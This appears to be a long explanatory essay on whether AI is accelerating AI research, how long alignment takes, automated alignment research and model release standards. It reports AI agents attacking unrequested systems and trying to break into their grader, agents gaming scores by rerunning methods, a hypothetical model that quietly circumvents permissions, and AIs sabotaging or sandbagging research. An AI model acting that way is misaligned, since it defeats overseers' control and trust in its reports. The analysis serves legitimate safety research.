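METR's 2026 review of Anthropic covered not only code but also how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic's own index showed a 1.9-fold acceleration. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

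The acceleration is surprising because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as its cause. As METR explains, progress has depended on growing compute and each further gain gets harder, so other inputs would have had to increase remarkably to produce the acceleration. If the finding is right, progress was not strictly proportional to training compute, contrary to the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

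METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors more important in late 2025, according to Lorica. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, The Indian Express reported. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees answered with little effort, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A separate survey of 349 technical workers, described in METR's *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but METR doubts this lower figure too.

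A good rival explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

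This explanation fits OpenAI's growth, which stayed roughly constant after its own acceleration even though its researchers also use agents heavily. If AI help had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a second acceleration at OpenAI. However, the comparison relies on released models and could miss progress that OpenAI has kept internal.

Spending could also cause a temporary acceleration of this kind without faster growth in total compute. A company that uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while raising total compute by only 9 percent. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending. Outsiders can't check for such a shift, but METR could at Anthropic because it saw figures for training compute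 in each domain.

The baseline is another weakness. METR gives two possible reasons why its estimate drops when it includes other companies' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

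Part of the rise could come from a bigger model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. The Mythos models are larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so in that reading the jump came from Anthropic paying for a larger model, and only the faster growth afterwards needs another explanation.

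METR's review is the best outside evidence on whether AI researchers can loosen the limits on progress, because its evaluators saw data that would help decide among these explanations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in the public report in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

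### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

Anthropic's own estimates in the preceding months were lower:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Private version of that report | Just below 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's review, November | 1.9 |

The figures for the two system cards come from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The 1.7 and 1.9 figures differ because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

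In the August report, Anthropic said that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's figure of 1.9 instead compares the pace in 2026 with the pace in the past. The two comparisons give the same number only if the old pace would have continued without AI.

METR's central estimates show how much the overall speedup in progress can differ from the speedup due to AI. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.18 times the old rate. AI then made research 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast as it would otherwise have been. So METR could be right that the pace had nearly doubled, and Anthropic could be right that AI had not doubled it. AI's effect could also be larger than the overall speedup. If gains were getting harder and the pace would otherwise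 have dropped to 0.8 of the old rate, AI made research about 2.4 times as fast.

METR still disagreed with how Anthropic described its evidence. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private August report said it was plausible that the company had already exceeded a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

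A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to meet the threshold, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic's prospectus said only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, though, and the threshold concerns overall progress, so a reader could reasonably disagree with her.

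METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report. It found that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. The later findings describe that situation, since most of AI's help at Anthropic comes from assisting people.

### Whether the acceleration can continue by itself

A doubling could be a one-off improvement or the start of a feedback loop in which better AI does better research and produces even better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, introduces an economic model of whether this feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

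Progress speeds up only if each advance makes research faster by a larger factor than it makes the next advance harder. Advances make later ones harder because they use up some of the easier ideas. Suppose each advance makes research 50 percent faster and the next advance 20 percent harder. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.2/1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. If each advance instead makes the next one 80 percent harder, the second takes 14.4 months, and progress slows down even though AI has made researchers much more productive.

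A twofold increase in pace could therefore occur in either world. To tell the two apart, METR's data would have to show the pace still rising after developers had fully adopted AI assistance, without faster growth in compute or human staff. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) also matters, because if it is below 1, a shortage of compute for experiments eventually limits what extra AI labour can add.

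METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in methods, data or compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Seeing no bottlenecks for the next year also doesn't show that the feedback will sustain itself.

### What a training delay could reveal

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is a chance to see what happens when one input pauses while research continues. On the compute view, the next model should arrive about six weeks late with roughly the abilities it would have had anyway, and the company should stay that far behind its old path. On the discovery view, researchers keep learning during the delay, so a run that starts in January should use better methods and make up some of the lost time. On the prerequisite view, further training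 of existing models should bring smaller and smaller gains until the new base model is ready.

One delay will be hard to interpret. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), so if research slows, the reassignment may be the reason. The expected effect of the delay is also small. By dprkay's estimate, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, or a little over 3 points in six weeks. Two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same pretrained model differ by half that amount.

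Evaluators would therefore need dated scores for internal models and records of how many people and chips the company assigned to research before, during and after the delay. Similar records from several companies would help separate the effect of a pause from ordinary variation between models. Measures other than benchmarks would help too. In August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had accelerated them.

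Anthropic could also test this more directly by training small models with the methods it would have used in November and with those it chooses in January, giving both the same amount of compute. The difference in performance would measure what six weeks of research had added. Anthropic should repeat the comparison at several sizes, since Gundlach and colleagues found that an improvement can look minor in a small model but be very large in a big one.

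## Whether alignment can be bought or needs its own time

Researchers could measure what six weeks of research had added to capability by comparing small models. But Anthropic delayed its training run for the sake of safety, and nobody has an equally simple way to measure what six weeks add to alignment. Alignment researchers disagree about whether more people and chips would speed up their work much, or whether it will take a certain number of years regardless of budget.

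### Four pieces of 25 years

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in 2022 that calendar time is the scarce resource. In his simplified example, it takes 1,000 person-years of research to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers can divide 900 of those person-years into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 form four 25-year pieces, which can't be divided further because each step in a piece depends on the one before.

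Forty researchers could finish this project in 25 years. Four would take the long pieces, and the other 36 would each do five of the 180 short ones. Hiring more researchers would not finish it sooner, because the long pieces would still take 25 years.

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away and the serial work takes 25. Research that completed all 900 person-years of the parallel work but brought AGI two years closer would make the project fail, because only 24 years would remain for the serial work. Soares was answering people at AI companies who say their research helps alignment more than it advances capability. He thinks most such research does more harm than good.

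Losing two years is decisive only because of the numbers Soares chose. If AGI were 40 years away, the loss would not matter, and if it were ten years away, the long pieces of work would not be finished with or without the trade. Nobody knows how long the serial work takes. If it is equally likely to take any time up to 50 years, the chance of finishing it is 52 percent with 26 years available and 48 percent with 24. If the parallel work had only an even chance of getting done without the trade, and was certain to get done with it, the trade would raise the chance of finishing everything from 26 to 48 percent. Soares's argument therefore also depends on his claim that the parallel work is not what is delaying alignment.

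He bases that claim on the history of science. Many people can observe the behaviour of AI systems at once, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is much harder to divide among them. Fields have often built on slightly wrong concepts until younger researchers, trained in the old framework, found a better one. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough however many people join, and even 25 seems fast to him.

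Readers of his post objected that nearly all his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, and that engineering can go much faster when a country puts a lot of resources into it, as in wartime. A defender answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve, even in principle. Once someone works that out, the defender said, many engineers could help.

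Another reader questioned whether alignment needs a complete theory. Rough methods that work on today's systems might be enough to get those systems' help with aligning slightly stronger ones, as long as the methods stay ahead of capabilities at every step. Most AI companies are now betting on something like this. If they are right, either no part of alignment takes 25 years, or AI can do the parts that would take people that long much faster.

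### Researchers who do not stack

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. He had noticed talented newcomers usually start their own research direction and do little to speed up anyone else's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the most influential people in the field, had research programmes that contributed little to each other. In Jones's formula for the pace of discovery, this would mean a λ close to zero.

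Researchers who don't speed each other up can still be worth paying for, because they can pursue different directions, each with its own chance of success. If each direction independently has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 40 percent with ten directions and 87 percent with forty. The extra thirty add much less if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

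Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, shares Soares's worry that serial time is short but draws a different conclusion. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), he argues that since the existing teams may not have enough time, there should be more teams, working on approaches that would fail for different reasons.

Kidd thinks the main shortage is of research leads, people who can choose a problem and explain why solving it would help. Engineers and junior researchers are easier to train or hire. Redwood Research shrank partly because it could not find enough research managers. After a long hiring freeze, MIRI hired five people as soon as one suitable researcher joined. These are anecdotes from notes Kidd wrote for a discussion, but they suggest that money spent on mentors and students now produces research leads only after a delay.

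### Alignment as an experimental science

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who went on to work on alignment at OpenAI, gave a more optimistic account in 2023. He estimated that there were about 300 technical alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. He argued that the lack of progress was almost no evidence that the problem is hard, because the same effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4. He saw alignment as a machine-learning problem that researchers could study with experiments, and he called for something like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines.

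Warp Speed did save time with money. The government paid for several candidate vaccines at once, and for factories before anyone knew which candidates worked. But scientists had been developing the underlying methods for decades, and a trial could show whether a vaccine worked by counting infections. Alignment has a shorter history and no measure as clear as an infection count. Aschenbrenner himself pointed out that the usual methods rely on people to judge a model's behaviour, and that people will not be able to do this reliably once models surpass them.

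Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that alignment research becomes more productive as models improve. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying the alignment risks of those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

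An incident from July 2026 supports him on the first point. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Some alignment research has to wait until models are capable of such behaviour, because researchers can't learn from it before then.

Soares answered a similar argument in 2022. He expected that when such models arrived, the field would have plenty of researchers but very few years to do the work. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants to slow capability progress so that alignment research has time to use the models. They still disagree about how much of the work must be done in sequence once the models exist.

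### OpenAI's four-year deadline

The clearest attempt to put alignment on a schedule began on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set a four-year deadline for working out how to steer AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team formed to do this.

An OpenAI team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*. If that worked, OpenAI could get more alignment research done by buying more chips. The team also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its methods detected them.

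OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. That amount was fixed and would not grow as the company acquired more compute. If OpenAI's compute had quadrupled every year, the promised amount would have been just over 1 percent of the total after two years.

Even so, half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got the compute it was promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote as he left that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

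In December 2023, the team reported training GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a much weaker model, to study how people might one day have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 did far better than the weaker model, but not as well as when it was trained on correct answers.

We can't tell from this history whether a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have produced a solution by July 2027, because the team had neither the compute nor the time. The history therefore refutes neither Soares's argument nor Aschenbrenner's. It does show that a dated promise about safety can fail before the research has been properly tried, when products compete for the same chips. OpenAI later said it had met its date for an automated research intern, a goal with obvious commercial value.

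A fully funded team would also have had to convince the machine-learning and safety community in July 2027 that it had a solution, which OpenAI had said would take both evidence and arguments. A vaccine maker can show that fewer people fell ill without relying on such arguments.

### Which results people can check

In 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, published a long analysis of automated alignment research that focused on checking the work. His goal is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, because an aligned superintelligence would meet that description. Such an AI could work much faster than people on whatever problems remain.

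Training an AI to do research, or trusting its results, requires some way of telling good work from bad. Carlsmith sorts research by how people do this:

| How people judge the work | Example from alignment | How well people have done at it |
|---|---|---|
| By a number | Making a model cheat less often on coding tests | Well, if the number measures the right thing |
| By experiment | Working out how a model arrives at an answer | Well, in sciences such as physics and biology |
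| By argument alone | Deciding whether a safety plan covers every serious danger | Poorly, as in philosophy and futurism |

The last kind, which he calls conceptual research, covers only questions that neither an experiment nor a proof can settle. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because physicists could test its predictions.

Capability research relies less on argument than alignment research does. A developer trains a model, runs benchmarks, and later sees whether customers pay for it. Mistakes come to light, and the developer can try again. The most important question in alignment is what a powerful model would do if it had a real chance to cause a disaster, and nobody can safely test this. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or staged situations, and then judge how well the results apply to the real case.

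Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies will spend money on finding good ways to check AI work, since they need them for biology, business and capability research as well as for alignment. But he does not rely on this, because AI might speed up capability research long before it can do the rest of science, and mistakes in those other fields may be less dangerous than mistakes in alignment.

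He proposes starting with experimental alignment research, where people can judge the results, and using a great deal of it to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. Researchers could train an AI on easy problems, see whether its skill carries over to harder ones they can still check, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't check. A commenter pointed out that an AI that has learned to produce work that looks good to people would pass every test people can mark but still fail on those problems.

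Another critic thought Carlsmith had underestimated how much experiments depend on concepts. He had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. He thought one of the experiments had measured something other than what the experimenters believed, and repeating it would not have revealed the mistake. Carlsmith replied that scientists could test such an explanation once somebody had suggested it. The critic answered that this helps only when somebody does suggest it. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing a particular idea, but a report that nothing is missing gives them nothing to check.

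Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of Britain's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous model is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. An AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under examination that it is in a test.

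Errors can also come from combining the evidence. Suppose five tests each have a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous model. All five will pass it one time in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same flaw. Copies of one AI share their training and probably many of their blind spots, so results from a thousand copies may contain far less independent evidence than they appear to. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues note that here a company might deploy the model before that happens.

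Carlsmith also considers the danger that an AI secretly has its own goals and sabotages the research or holds back its best work. He would prefer to detect or prevent this, or to use AIs that have no long-term goals. Failing that, people could accept research from an untrustworthy AI if they could check it very thoroughly, which again favours experimental work.

Even honest and capable AI researchers could run out of time. Suppose human checking takes up a fifth of the time in an alignment project and a twentieth in a capability project. By Amdahl's formula, AI could make the alignment project at most five times faster and the capability project up to twenty times faster. Alignment research could then speed up and still fall behind capability research. Carlsmith therefore thinks holding back capability remains extremely important even if automation succeeds.

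### Ten failures and a team of AI researchers

By August 2026 AI agents could do part of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten problems that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), making up facts, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The automated researchers were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and they tried to improve small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

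Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up as a short paper, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use test data. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

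On each of three to five tests per problem, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before)/(1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. This mean falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest.

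The leading methods improved results on all ten problems, including on a test for each that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them held up when an auditing program questioned the models in conversation. In extra runs on sycophancy, however, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

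Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison between people and agents as a direct contest, because the people had one try and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which also favours lucky scores. The scoring disadvantaged anyone with a single try, since an idea that improved four tests and left the fifth unchanged would have scored zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

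The agents also did about as well when they chose their own starting point as when they began from a human idea. In a single trial on sycophancy, agents that could read each other's results closed 23 percent of the gap, compared with 17 percent for agents that couldn't. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers' efforts can add up when they share a score and can build on each other's code. Soares, by contrast, was writing about people who did not agree on what the problem was.

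In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The training used only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the early version's score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

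Monitoring caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from detected cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues also expect harder problems to take more time. The agents could make so many attempts because each training run took only half an hour. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and extra chips would not shorten those experiments. They fear that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

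### Failures nobody has measured

Their results would mean much more if fixing the failures that researchers can measure also reduced the ones they can't. There is some reason to hope it does, because as the agents' test scores rose, the models also did better in the open-ended audits, which the agents had not trained for. The improvement did not carry over when agents worked on only one test, so using several different tests seems to push them towards making a real change in the models' behaviour.

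Different kinds of misbehaviour can also have a common cause. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Training a model to behave well in one area might similarly improve its behaviour in others.

But the unseen tests and the audits in Chen's study still covered the same ten failures. They show that the agents had reduced deception in general, not just on one test, but they can't show that a model has become safer in ways nobody thought to examine. Fixing one failure can make another worse, so the Sonnet 5 experiment targeted all ten together. The study also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier models now undergo.

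A developer could get better evidence by training a model against nine of ten failures and measuring the tenth. If the model reliably improved on the tenth, whichever failure it was, that would be a good reason to expect progress on unknown failures as well. But a model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass on all ten and still act differently when it had something to gain.

For now, progress on measured failures should count as progress on those failures, but only as weak evidence about a much more capable model. It is still useful because each problem that agents can handle leaves more time for the questions that people can settle only by argument.

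### How much safety a month buys

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei said that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei didn't explain why he believes safe AI is possible, or how he would find out that he was wrong.

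The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping. He thinks a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations.

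The measures now under discussion would delay the full automation of AI research by months at most. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Lifland estimates that this would cause a delay of about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout, and the six-week postponement of its training run would cause a delay of only two or three days. These are middle values from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is a little too low.

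The main disagreement is over how much reliable safety a month of research adds, which determines whether a few months matter. If each month removed 10 percent of the remaining risk, two years would remove about 92 percent of it. If each month removed 2 percent, the same reduction would take around ten years. Formal models of how long to wait need a figure like this, which nobody has measured. Amodei and Lifland may also have different standards in mind, since greatly reducing a risk is easier than knowing with high confidence how to avoid it.

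"Reliable" is the hardest part to establish. Chen's agents achieved a lot in two days on problems that came with a score, as one would expect from Amodei's optimism. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. explain why agents may not progress as quickly on problems without a score. Alignment can also get worse from one model to the next, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, so a month's gains on the current model may not carry over to the next one.

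Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on earlier generations of models to predict which new or rare failures will appear in the next one, which would help to measure the missing figure. Developers could publish these predictions before a training run and compare them with what evaluators later find. Steadily improving predictions would be evidence that each month of research was adding to what developers know about the next model. If evaluators kept finding serious failures that nobody had predicted, Lifland's many years would look more realistic.

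## What it would mean for a model to be ready for release

A company that has just trained a model has to decide what to do with it using the evidence it has now, even if alignment research needs many more years. Whether the model is ready for release depends on what people will use it for, where they will use it, and what standard the developer or a regulator has set, so the same model can be ready for one job and unfit for another.

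### One model, three uses

Imagine a model with a single known fault. In about one long task in a thousand, when it lacks permission to do something, it looks for a way around the restriction and does not tell anyone. How much this matters depends on where the model works:

| Use | What the fault could do | When people would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat without tools | Very little, because the model has no files or permissions | At once, if an answer looks odd |
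| Research inside the company | Corrupt experiments, or weaken the monitoring of later models | Perhaps weeks later, when results don't add up |
| Unsupervised work with tools | Damage or expose a customer's systems | Perhaps only after the harm |

The developer could reasonably release this model as a chatbot but not use it for the other two jobs. If employees gave it 5,000 long research tasks a day, the fault would appear about five times daily, sometimes in work on the model's own successors. Better safeguards could change the decision without any change to the model. For example, a person could approve every command that touches a protected system, though the work would then no longer be unsupervised.

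These uses can't be ranked from safe to dangerous. A model that gives expert advice on viruses might suit a small team of vetted scientists but be unfit for public chat, even if it never breaks a rule, because the danger comes from the people who use it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a fixed order of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Once a model is deployed internally, employees can let it reach the internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported, so from then on OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls built around it. This order makes sense for a model that might misbehave, but it is less suited to one whose main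 danger is misuse, because most of that risk comes with external deployment.

### Capability thresholds and matching safeguards

Frontier developers first defined readiness through capability thresholds. A developer names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes tests meant to reveal everything a model can do, and when to halt development or deployment if the safeguards are not good enough.

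OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it could open up new routes to such harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds.

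Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started from the same idea and matched capabilities to numbered safety levels. The version that took effect in February 2026 keeps some thresholds, including the one for a doubling in the pace of research, but relies more on risk reports, in which Anthropic describes the threats from its models and assesses its safeguards. It also drops a pledge to pause when safeguards fall short.

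A threshold is useful because the developer commits to it before seeing the model, when it has less reason to loosen it. But the developer can reserve the right to change the threshold later. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Even so, a competitor's release could make a model "ready" without any new evidence about the model itself.

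It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, as the disagreement between Cotra and Anthropic over research speed showed. Thresholds measure what a model can do, so they are little help in judging the imaginary model with the permissions fault, whose problem is how it tends to behave.

### Safety cases

A safety case covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make that argument and cannot rely on an absence of bad test results alone. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to developing a model as well as deploying it, and notes that deployment comes in many types and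 degrees.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer can make in a safety case. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a disaster. If it is able, the developer can argue that monitoring and restrictions would stop it, and if those might fail, that the model can be trusted not to try. Each argument is harder to support than the one before, so a safety case tends to need more evidence as models improve. Safety cases also overlap with thresholds. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* quotes a 2025 plan by Anthropic to respond to one threshold with an "affirmative case" that would name the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

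In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody expected.

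According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require someone outside the training team to look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissent report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

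A dissent report is a good remedy for wishful thinking, but its writers and the people who hold the vetoes all work for the company. OpenAI wants auditors to have enough access to check the case. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI has since said that it uses safety cases, but outsiders can't judge how strong they are without reading them.

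### What the law requires before release

California, New York and the European Union all regulate frontier models, and none of them requires a licence before release.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a report giving the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a summary of its risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The act doesn't set a level of risk above which a model may not be released, so a company can comply by describing its own standard and then keeping to it.

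New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

European rules come closer to a test of readiness. They require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and most leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how. Under the code, a company writes down criteria for which risks it will accept and goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if the model meets them. It sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office around the time of release. The company still chooses the criteria, but a regulator can demand changes or, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn.

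OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it only uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. For now, legal readiness mostly means having a standard, applying it and telling the authorities, and none of these laws specifies how safe a model must be before release.

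### Pachocki's common limits

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a standard that would apply before a model exists. He argues, in the post in which OpenAI released its loss figures, that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, so he would limit pretraining. Developers would agree on a level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, and promise not to go below it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on a new limit and milestone, and so on.

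His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects today's methods of auditing alignment to get worse as loss falls, so the limit would apply just as models were becoming harder to audit.

A loss limit has a practical advantage over a capability threshold. Developers can forecast loss from small models before an expensive run begins, so a company could cancel or shrink a run that would break the limit. A company usually learns that a model has crossed a capability threshold when the model is already running on its computers.

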